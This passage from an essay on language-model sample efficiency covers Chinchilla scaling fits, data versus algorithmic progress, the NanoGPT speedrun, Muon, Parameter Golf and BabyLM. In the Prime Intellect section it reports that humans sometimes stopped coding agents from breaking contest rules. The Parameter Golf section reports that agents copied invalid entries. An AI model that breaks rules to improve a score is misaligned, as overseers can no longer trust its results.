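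The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from a chart in the original paper by reading off the position and colour of each point. The formula fitted them badly, for two reasons. The team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the original researchers later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, got this fit instead:

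L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should get about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give about 20, which matches the ratio that the team used in training and that its two other methods supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this corrected ratio barely changes across three sets of parameter counts for the original models, even though the counts differ by up to 15.2%.

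### Unlimited parameters

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations, so on a fixed budget a model with 1% more parameters can read about 1% less text. The extra parameters shrink the size penalty by about α percent, and the lost text raises the data penalty by about β percent. As long as the gain is larger than the loss, it pays to make the model bigger. The best split is where they cancel out:

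αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty, so the two together are 1 + β/α times the data penalty.

Now hold the loss constant and let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow until it equals the old total, which is 1 + β/α times its old value. Since the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, the text can shrink by a factor of

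(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The factor is 8.5 with the original exponents and 7.1 with the corrected ones. Patel's "factor of ~10" is the same result, rounded up.

Chinchilla itself shows how quickly the savings run out. With the corrected constants, its size penalty is 0.081 and its data penalty 0.075, for a loss of 1.97. These are the combinations that would give the same loss:

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Reduction in text | Compute relative to Chinchilla |
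|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | none | 1× |
| 700 billion | 389 billion | 3.6× | 2.8× |
| 7 trillion | 255 billion | 5.5× | 18× |
| 70 trillion | 215 billion | 6.5× | 153× |
| Unlimited | 188 billion | 7.4× | Unlimited |

The last reduction is slightly above 7.1 because Chinchilla is not exactly at the best split. A tenfold increase in parameters is a fairly good trade because it saves most of the text that a larger model can save, for less than three times the compute. Further increases take far more compute and save little more text.

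Chinchilla was trained on 7,000 times as many tokens as a person sees by Patel's figure of 200 million. With unlimited parameters, it would still need 940 times as many tokens as a person. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, unlimited parameters would reduce the ratio from 50,000 to about 7,000. Patel concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

Knoche uses the same law to explain part of human sample efficiency. Evolution could add synapses if the brain used more energy, but it couldn't lengthen childhood very much, so the brain ended up with a great many synapses (N) and very little data (D). He estimates that the brain has about 15 times as many synapses as the rumoured number of parameters in one of the largest current models. By the corrected formula, though, 15 times as many parameters reduce the text needed only about fourfold.

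### Weak points in the calculation

Patel wrote that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. A, B and E do drop out, but the exponents matter a great deal. If a developer always splits the budget in the best way, the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). That exponent is about 0.15 in size with the original constants and 0.18 with the corrected ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach of MIT and colleagues, reports only 0.093 from its own experiments and cites another group that got 0.092 to 0.106. The DeepMind team found that parameters and text should grow in step, which means α and β are equal. In that case 0.093 implies 0.186 for each, and unlimited parameters would reduce the text needed by a factor of about 40.

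The calculation also assumes the best split between parameters and training text, and companies often choose a different one. A smaller model trained on more text costs more to train but less to run, which matters when millions of people use it. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that frontier models may train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla ratio suggests. Most of such a model's avoidable loss comes from its small size, so adding parameters would save much more text than the calculation assumes. At 100 times the usual ratio, the corrected formula gives a factor of about 180, or about 670 with both exponents at 0.186. Patel's number could therefore be too low by well over an order of magnitude. His conclusion still holds, because dividing the 50,000-fold gap by 670 leaves a factor of about 75.

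All these figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so even Chinchilla lay outside the range. The DeepMind team also found that the best achievable loss did not follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so projections from small models differed from those based on larger ones. Five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main fit because the formula describes them poorly, predicting lower losses than they had. These runs came closest to having very many parameters and very little text. A person with 200 million tokens and 150 trillion synapses would have about one token per 750,000 synapses.

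The DeepMind team, however, wasn't trying to get the most out of a limited amount of text. Its models read most of their text only once, so D measured both how much text a model saw and how much it was trained. The data penalty therefore combines the effects of too little text and too little training. Training on the same text several times can reduce the effect of too little training without any new text.

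Gwern, the pseudonymous essayist who wrote *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, objected on LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *Scaling hypothesis 2*, that the Chinchilla law describes only how to make the best use of compute for old transformers trained in one particular way. It therefore gives, in his view, at most a loose lower bound on how sample-efficient neural networks could be. He pointed to work that improved sample efficiency about tenfold by training on the same text repeatedly, averaging several models and using heavier regularization, which are the methods used in the NanoGPT Slowrun contest.

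Gwern proposes training extremely large models on small, varied and heavily filtered text datasets, with unusually large update steps. He expects such models to do badly until late in training, so the method would look like a failure in a short trial. Another commenter noted that nobody has come close to training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 million tokens. Until somebody does, there will be no evidence for the formula or the proposal in the range that matters for comparing models with people.

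Others doubted that comparisons should hold loss constant. A reader of Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site observed that people would do far worse than language models at guessing the next token, so comparing them at equal loss makes little sense. Another reader argued that a small drop in loss might take a model past a threshold after which it learns new tasks from far fewer examples. Such a threshold would undercut Patel's argument, but the reader gave no evidence that one exists.

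### Algorithms that pay off at scale

If size alone does so little, better algorithms might do more. The usual measure of algorithmic progress is how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of about three per year.

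Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by measuring the contribution of individual innovations. They took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older one, such as the method for adjusting parameters or the way the network keeps track of word order. No single change made as much as a twofold difference. All the changes since the LSTM together gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Even including published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the total was less than 100.

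They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 kept pace with the modern one at every size, so those improvements did not become more valuable with scale.

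Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of a large 2023 training run, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. At that scale, the switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, the switch to Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters for another factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times larger than this total.

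The change in ratio shows that compute efficiency can rise while sample efficiency falls. An earlier scaling law had favoured larger models, and GPT-3 was trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, instead of one with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Ho and colleagues estimate that the change cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4, with larger savings at larger scale. But a developer with GPT-3's compute would have needed 3.4 times as much text to benefit.

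The extrapolation is the weakest part of Gundlach and colleagues' argument. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the earlier estimate, objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOPs and that Gundlach and colleagues extended the trends by about five orders of magnitude. How much an innovation depends on scale might change with scale. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they used small models and that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, as the rematch by Melis and colleagues suggests.

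Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept the finding but suggest another explanation, that researchers may have developed algorithms that favour scale because compute was growing. If so, they might find other kinds of improvement once compute stops growing, and the past dependence on scale would be weak evidence of how fast algorithms could improve on a fixed compute budget.

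### Better text

Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data, which some people in the field consider the main source of progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. He compared Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, a much stronger model from 2025. Their designs are nearly identical, but Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 trained on large amounts of artificial text made to teach mathematics, programming and answers to test questions. Millidge presented this as an impression from his own work and suggested testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

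In September 2026, Patel and Han published almost exactly that experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which contains web pages that a trained classifier picked as useful. Patel and Han trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOPs. Since losses on different collections can't be compared, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

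Over the six years, newer text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and newer recipes to using 3.7 times as much. Patel and Han put the joint improvement at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the period, which is less than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate ones. The experiment therefore supports the claim that text improved more than recipes, but it doesn't cleanly separate their contributions.

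The experiment was also tiny: by the usual formula, GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest runs. Patel and Han suspect that good text matters most for small models, which have limited capacity, while large ones can absorb almost any text. They also say that compute efficiency is the wrong measure for much model research, whose main achievement was to make very large training runs possible without breakdowns. The choice of benchmarks mattered too. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the tests reward knowledge of ordinary English prose.

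A model trained on UltraFineWeb gets more from each token because the collection's builders threw out the less useful pages. Another learner given the same pages might gain just as much. Sample efficiency compares learners on the same examples, so most of the factor of 12 doesn't count as a gain in sample efficiency. The factor also came largely from choosing among existing pages, and Patel and Han point out that such selection can yield only limited gains.

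### Imitation and trial and error

In an earlier essay, Patel supports his view of data with Epoch AI's report that models with downloadable parameters trail the best closed models by only about four months. He reasons that competitors can copy data easily by sending questions to a commercial model and training their own model on its answers, a form of distillation. They can't copy its hyperparameters or training tricks this way, so catching up would take longer if those mattered most.

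The four-month lag fits Patel's explanation but doesn't establish it, because fast catch-up has other possible causes. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. At the tenfold rate, a company four months behind needs less than half the leader's compute, whatever the source of the improvement. Algorithms spread as well, and the yearly recipes in Patel and Han's experiment were all public. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that catch-up could slow if leading companies keep both data and algorithms to themselves.

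He also describes reinforcement learning on language models as an expensive way to produce data. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic checker picks out the successful attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it has a 0.1% chance on each try, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance is one in a million, all 1,000 attempts will almost certainly fail. So companies also pay experts to show the model how to do the work, which makes it succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to be useful.

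Much of the recent progress seems to have come from reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from further training and more compute for reinforcement learning. This fits Patel's account, but it doesn't show how much of the gains came from the compute and how much from the tasks and worked examples that people wrote.

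### Whether the inefficiency matters

Patel accepts that inefficient training can still be profitable, because its cost is spread over all of a model's uses. If teaching a model a new skill costs $10 million in expert examples and computation, and customers use the skill ten million times, the training costs $1 per use. Patel compares this with a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before they could program. Nobody would pay to train such a person, because they could work on only one project at a time. Patel takes the growth in AI companies' revenue as evidence that training models on common tasks creates enormous value even without human-level efficiency.

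One reader, who works on open models, went further and called the focus on sample efficiency a mistake. He argued that companies do better to build on the strengths of their current methods than to fix the weaknesses, because those methods are certain to keep improving, while nobody can predict when a breakthrough in learning will come. A commenter on Gwern's essay added that companies avoid risky changes to training now that their models make money.

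For a rare skill, the same $10 million spread over only 1,000 uses comes to $10,000 per use, and hiring a person is probably cheaper. Much work depends on knowledge that exists in a single company or changes every few months, and a model that needs thousands of examples may never get them. Patel expects such work to keep people employed, and says he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026. Millidge thinks the money spent on expert examples shows that companies still haven't built the central ability to learn, because they must cover every skill by hand. This made him expect human-level AI somewhat later.

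Patel agreed with the reader who works on open models that companies should keep scaling what works. He still thinks the gap is worth studying because it shows what models lack. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person and could also be copied, run faster and trained on far more data would be much more powerful than today's systems, and more frightening.

Patel describes the companies' plan as automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Another reader called this circular, since it relies on systems that learn inefficiently to discover efficient learning. A third replied that the search would be expensive but the plan is not contradictory, because automated researchers could test thousands of ideas about learning without learning like people themselves.

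Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends the plan but identifies a drawback. Today's models understand transformers because people have written many explanations and programs about them. If an AI invents a successor, no such material will exist, and a model that learns slowly from a few descriptions may understand its own invention less well than it understands older methods. The essay predicts that AI companies will overcome this with better training methods and artificial examples. It also predicts that data problems will prolong the period in which AI rapidly improves AI research, but probably not more than double its length.

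## NanoGPT speedrun and Parameter Golf: limited computation and plentiful text

Companies that train the largest language models have mostly run short of computing power before text, and the best-known public contest in language-model training, the NanoGPT speedrun, copies that situation on a small scale. Every entrant uses the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs), and has access to far more web text than a small model needs. The record belongs to whoever trains a model to a set level of quality in the least time.

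### The target and the rules

The researcher Keller Jordan started the NanoGPT speedrun in 2024. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), a run counts if the model's validation loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, is 3.28 or lower. That loss equals a perplexity of about 27, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 27 equally likely tokens. The threshold comes from a May 2024 run by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to roughly that loss in 45 minutes. His run became the first record.

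Entrants can change the network, the code and nearly everything else, but not the text or the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In January 2025 one entrant reached the target in 2.77 minutes with a different tokenizer, whose vocabulary was only about half as large. Jordan listed the run as notable but outside the rules. He added that it was no more data-efficient than the others, because it saved time by doing less arithmetic for each token.

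Training results vary by chance, and records often differ by less than a second, so entrants must repeat a run enough times to show, at the 1% significance level, that its average loss meets the target. The timing excludes some preparation, and entrants found ways to take advantage of this. Jordan eventually banned a compiler option that saved about three seconds of counted time but required 25 minutes of uncounted compilation.

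### Seventy-seven records

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, sorted all of these records in April 2026 by how deep the idea was and where it came from. Its estimates for the origin of the ideas multiply to roughly the whole speedup:

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Example |
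|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7× | Flash Attention 3, a library that speeds up one part of a transformer |
| Adapted from existing work with large changes | 3.0× | Extra links between distant layers, on a pattern from an older network design |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× | The Muon optimizer |

Sorting the ideas by depth gives a similar result. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate made training about 21 times faster, while the deep ones sped it up by a further factor of only 1.5. Shallow changes include adjusting one setting or upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks. The record once fell from 7.2 minutes to 5.03 mainly because a contributor started using a newly released PyTorch feature.

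Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, came from a new invention. The others mostly updated an old recipe with published research, so a good part of the 31-fold speedup came from starting with an outdated recipe. Since January 2025, a third of the records have used new ideas, but these mostly brought small gains. METR later estimated that optimizations the participants invented took them about eight times as much work per 1% gain in speed as those they imported.

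Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. METR rated none of them deep, but found them similar in this respect to other recent records. One agent, Station, noticed that the compiled code had silently ignored a setting for months, which no human contributor had spotted.

People disagree about whether such gains carry over to large models. METR points out that a model with 124 million parameters may behave very differently from one with 100 billion. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared the contest to hobbyists finding better ways to grow *E. coli*, and thought it unlikely to help the companies that train the largest models. Jordan concedes that some of the tricks probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. But in October 2024 he enlarged the speedrun model to 1.5 billion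 parameters, with almost no other changes, and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense at a cost of $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's replication.

Many of the latest improvements in Karpathy's own training program came from the speedrun. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy reported that he could beat the original GPT-2 on a combined score over 22 tests with three hours of training on an eight-GPU machine, for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019.

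### Muon

An optimizer is the rule for updating a model's parameters during training. For each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which measures how the loss, or the model's error, would respond to a small change in each parameter. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, uses running averages of the gradients to scale each parameter's step separately.

Muon works on whole matrices. Most of a transformer layer's parameters are in large matrices, and each matrix acts on its input along a set of independent directions, each with its own strength. In a typical gradient, a few directions are much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update changes the network mainly along those few. Muon takes the running average of the gradient and makes all its directions about equally strong before updating the parameters.

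In mathematical terms, any matrix G factors into U S Vᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and S holds their strengths, called singular values. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ, in which every strength is 1. Computing the factors exactly at each step would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix down to get X and then applies this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

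The formula leaves the directions unchanged and turns each strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, strengths of 0.5 and 0.01 become 0.77 and 0.70, so the first is only about 10% larger than the second instead of fifty times as large. The strengths never settle at exactly 1. Jordan and his collaborators chose constants that raise small values as fast as possible and let the results vary between about 0.68 and 1.13, because this variation made little difference in their experiments.

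They developed many of these details in an earlier speed contest on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. In the NanoGPT speedrun, Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024. Jordan puts its sample efficiency at about 1.5 times that of Adam, for less than 2% more running time. The developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used Muon to train them. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. METR suggests that we should expect this kind of idea to transfer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that innovations whose benefit grows with scale are the most valuable.

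### Less text, then fifty times more

The speedrun is timed, so one way to finish sooner is to train on fewer tokens. Karpathy's run used 10 billion. By early 2025 the record run took three minutes and used 0.73 billion. The time had fallen 15-fold and the number of tokens almost 14-fold, so the machine was processing tokens at nearly the same rate as before, about 4 million a second. Relative to Karpathy's run, and at this one level of loss, the contest had produced a data-efficiency multiple of about 14×, although its rules did not require any improvement in data efficiency.

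This worked only because the better methods were also fast. If a new method needs half the text but takes three times as long over each token, its run lasts one and a half times as long, and it loses. Muon won because it needed a third less text and added almost no time. Training several models and averaging their predictions would not be competitive here. Neither would going over the same text twice, since new text takes no longer to process. The rules of a rival contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, describe speedruns as contests that "assume infinite data", and its organisers fixed the text instead so that slow methods could compete.

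In the autumn of 2026 the record stood at 39.9 seconds. On October 28, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a run of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than Karpathy's 45 minutes. This one step cut the time by 83%, slightly more than the 81% cut by all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined.

Herman Brunborg noticed that the CPUs sat mostly idle while the GPUs trained the model, so he used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. For short sequences of tokens, called n-grams, the table lists which tokens came next and how often. When the model predicts a token, it gets the most common continuations as hints, and during training it learns how much weight to give them.

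Ordinary training hardly lets a language model memorize a passage that occurs only once or twice, and the table makes up for this. Brunborg's validation text includes lines from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur between one and five times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss between 3.4 and 4.6, while the record model's loss is between 0.03 and 0.19. Famous passages account for only a small part of the gain, and most of it comes from stock phrases and everyday text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

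In one respect the table is very sample-efficient, because it can recall a passage after a single occurrence. But it only helps when the same run of tokens appears again, and that happens often only if the table is built from an enormous amount of text. Counting the text in the table, Brunborg's run used about 50 times as much text as the record run of early 2025 and almost four times as much as Karpathy's. The fastest run is less sample-efficient than the 45-minute run that the contest started from. The rules don't penalize using more text.

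### The cost of finding a recipe

At Karpathy's price of about $24 an hour for an eight-GPU machine, the 1.43-minute run of March 2026 cost 57 cents. Developing the training recipe cost far more, but the contest doesn't record how much.

In July 2026 METR tried to estimate the hours of work behind the speedrun records. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 records between them. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six of those records, which together cut training time by 9.8%. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. One contributor spent about 20 hours looking for something to improve before he found the idea behind a 0.7% gain. For the full list of records, METR had a language model estimate the hours from the code and the discussion around it, then raised the estimates by 58% because the model had underestimated the hours for the six records the contributors had described.

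The total came to about 1,650 hours of work by April 2026, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. Since January 2025, each further 1% of speed has taken around 16 hours, or $2,500. Before that, 1% cost only about $200, because contributors could take ideas from existing papers, and the estimate excludes the cost of producing those papers. METR calls all these figures highly uncertain. The total also excludes GPUs, on which the two contributors had spent about $3,000 to $4,000 each.

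METR then had six AI models work as agents to speed up the March 2026 recipe. Each had up to $10,000 for its own running costs and for experiments on 32 GPUs. To compare them with people, METR defined an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person only on a smaller budget. Claude Opus 4.8 made the recipe about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300.

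These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If people need only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The agents spent 70 to 90% of most budgets on wasteful experiments, but METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the final speedup much. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two models' ideas good enough to adopt, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

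Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their recipes. Any search on this scale has the same problem, because a test at the 1% level passes about one in a hundred recipes that are right at the edge of the target. An agent that tries a thousand such recipes can expect about ten false successes. Repeating the best runs catches most of these, but it doesn't help when thousands of choices have gradually fitted the recipe to the validation text, since the repeated runs use the same text.

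### Ten thousand runs for sixty steps

The largest published search took place on the speedrun's optimizer track. Entrants all train the same network on the same text and can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the starting values of the parameters. The winner is whoever reaches a loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps. There is no time limit, so a slow optimizer can win if it needs fewer steps. Each step reads a new batch of text, so training in fewer steps also uses less text. Of the speedrun's tracks, this one comes closest to measuring sample efficiency.

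Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company, which builds tools for training AI models, set two coding agents to work on this track in May. Over two weeks the agents made about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 hours on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. They lowered the step count from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930, a 2% gain that took more than 230 GPU-hours for each step saved. The record table lists the 2,930-step recipe but not the 10,000 runs behind it.

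The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they depended on people for the methods. In one phase Prime Intellect accepted only new ideas, and neither agent beat the baseline. The winning recipe used Contra-Muon, a variant that a human contributor had proposed in public. Claude found the variant only because it had stopped working and Prime Intellect restarted it, which made it check the contest's latest proposals. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to stop them from breaking the rules.

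In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, the agents had no internet access and started from a plain recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The company made 153 attempts with 18 models, using eight H200s per attempt. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so the company started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one.

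Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, or about 1,670 GPU-hours. Claude Opus 5 came second with 2,920, and the best human claim at the time was 2,600. Almost every model found the same useful ideas, but the better ones ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the recipe, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 used about an eighth of the computation that the agents had used in May and got further than they did. It had no access to other people's work during the run, although some of its knowledge may have come from papers in its training data. None of the 153 attempts produced a fundamentally new method.

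### AlgoPerf

A contest can include part of the search in its score. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this in AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms. The contest measures how long each submitted algorithm takes to reach a target on several fixed tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. All entries run on the same hardware, and entrants can't change the models or the data.

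AlgoPerf has two sets of rules for tuning. Under the first, an entrant submits a range for each of the algorithm's hyperparameters. Each task is then run with five settings from those ranges, and the fastest run counts, so an algorithm that works only after hundreds of trials does badly. Under the second, the algorithm must do any tuning itself during the timed run.

In the first AlgoPerf competition, in 2024, the winner under the first set of rules was 28% faster than the standard method, and the winner under the second was 8% faster. Entrants must submit one algorithm for all the tasks, so they can't tailor it to a single model and target, as people have done in the speedrun for two years. AlgoPerf still doesn't count the months of research behind an entry, and like the speedrun, it rewards training in less time, not on less data.

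### Parameter Golf

In spring 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest that limited the size of the finished model as well as the training time. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the model's parameters and the training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100s. The training text again came from FineWeb. More than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries.

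The score was in bits per byte, which measures how well the model would compress text it had not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, an ideal compressor using its predictions needs log₂(1/p) bits to store that token. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The score is the total number of bits for the test text divided by its length in bytes, so lower is better. A byte is eight bits, so OpenAI's baseline model, which scored 1.2244, would have shrunk the text to about 15% of its original size.

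Parameter Golf divides the total loss by bytes instead of tokens, so entrants can choose their own tokenizer, which the speedrun forbids. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, but there are fewer of them, and the total loss reflects both effects. One entrant used this freedom to store capitalisation as separate tokens, so that the model didn't need one entry for a word at the start of a sentence and another for the same word elsewhere.

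Models in training usually store each parameter in 16 bits, and at that precision only 8 million parameters fit in 16 megabytes, before counting the code. The speedrun's 124 million parameters would take up 248 megabytes. Most of the techniques that OpenAI singled out were ways around the 16-megabyte limit.

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, 32 million parameters fit into the same space, but rounding each one introduces errors that add up. Several strong entries used versions of GPTQ, which rounds the parameters in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. GPTQ needs sample text to estimate which parameters matter most, and one entrant generated that text with the trained model itself.

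Another approach was to use the same parameters more than once. An ordinary transformer passes text through each layer once. Starting midway through training, one entrant's model passed it through the fourth and fifth layers repeatedly, which added computation without adding much to the file's size. OpenAI calls this the first accepted record entry to make such recurrent layers work.

Test-time training keeps updating the model during the test. The entry that introduced it to the contest scored the model on each piece of a document, then trained a small set of extra parameters on that piece before scoring the next, and reset those parameters at the end of the document. Scoring has to come first because a model that had already trained on a passage would have seen the answers. Of all the techniques in the contest, this one has the most to do with learning from few examples, because during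 the test the model learns only from the part of one document that it has already read.

Contestants could also look for ideas in the speedrun. OpenAI praises one entry for creating new mechanisms from scratch. The entry blended each token with the one before it and looked up features for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Speedrun contributors had set records with very similar ideas before Parameter Golf opened.

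OpenAI describes the winning record entries by their techniques rather than their final scores, but it gives scores for a separate track for unusual designs. Half of the entries on that track's leaderboard beat the baseline, and the best scored 1.12. A model with that score could compress the text to 14% of its original size, compared with 15.3% for the baseline.

A good score in Parameter Golf is weak evidence of sample efficiency, because text was not scarce. At the speed of Karpathy's run, eight H100s process about 2.2 billion tokens in ten minutes, and a smaller model processes text faster. The finished file holds 128 million bits, or about one bit for every 17 tokens processed, so entrants had to decide what information to keep. No model that small could memorise its training text, so overfitting, the main danger when examples are few, is hardly a concern.

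The corrected Chinchilla formula supports this. For a model with 16 million parameters, it gives a size penalty of about 1.5 and, after 2.2 billion tokens, a data penalty of about 0.8. The formula comes from larger models and different text, so the numbers are rough, but the size limit clearly hurts such a model more than any shortage of text does. The link between learning and compression in Solomonoff's theory matters most when data is scarce. With billions of tokens available, the size limit mainly tests how much of what the model learned its developer can fit into the file.

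Parameter Golf also did not count the computation that entrants used to search for a better entry. Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs, sponsored the contest with $1 million of computing time. At $24 an hour for eight H100s, that would pay for about 250,000 ten-minute runs, or more than 100 for every entry. The vast majority of entrants also mentioned using AI coding agents, which made ideas easy to try out and copy.

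Many entries were small changes to whichever entry led the table. This spread good ideas quickly, but when an entry broke the rules and got an unusually strong score, other people's agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it, which produced a string of invalid entries. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, too many for its staff to read, so it built a bot on Codex, its coding agent, to flag suspicious entries for human review. It also reproduced every entry on the record table before accepting the score.

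## BabyLM: learning language from a child's share of words

BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits training data, which the speedrun and Parameter Golf left plentiful. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and the organisers test how much of the language it has learned. The rules have never capped computation, but since 2025 they have limited how many times a model may train on the same text.

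### Why 100 million words

The figure comes from the study by Gilkerson and colleagues that Knoche also cites, which estimates that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) multiplied this by 12 years to get 24 to 84 million, and rounded up. By comparison, BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, trained on more than 3 billion words, and Meta's Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens.

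Part of the motive was practical, since a small model trained on little text is cheap enough for university groups to take part and try ideas that would cost too much at full scale. Even basic settings may need such experiments. Warstadt and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that researchers left one of BERT's settings, the share of words hidden during training, badly tuned for years.

The other motive was the study of human language. Many linguists argue that children must be born with constraints on grammar, because the sentences they hear fit many possible grammars, yet they reliably learn the right one. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. A neural network that learned the same rules without built-in grammar would be evidence against it, but only if the network had no large advantage over the child. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues point out in *Bigger is not always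 better* (2025) that a model trained on trillions of words may have seen thousands of times more examples of a rare construction than any child. Its training data may even include linguistics textbooks that explain the construction.

### The text and the tests

The first corpus came from ten sources. Film and television subtitles made up 31% of it, and encyclopedia articles in simple English another 15%. About 56% was transcribed or scripted speech, but only 5% came from CHILDES, an archive of recorded conversations with children. In 2024 the organisers raised the CHILDES share to 29% and dropped the ordinary Wikipedia articles. They also let entrants use their own text, within the same limit.

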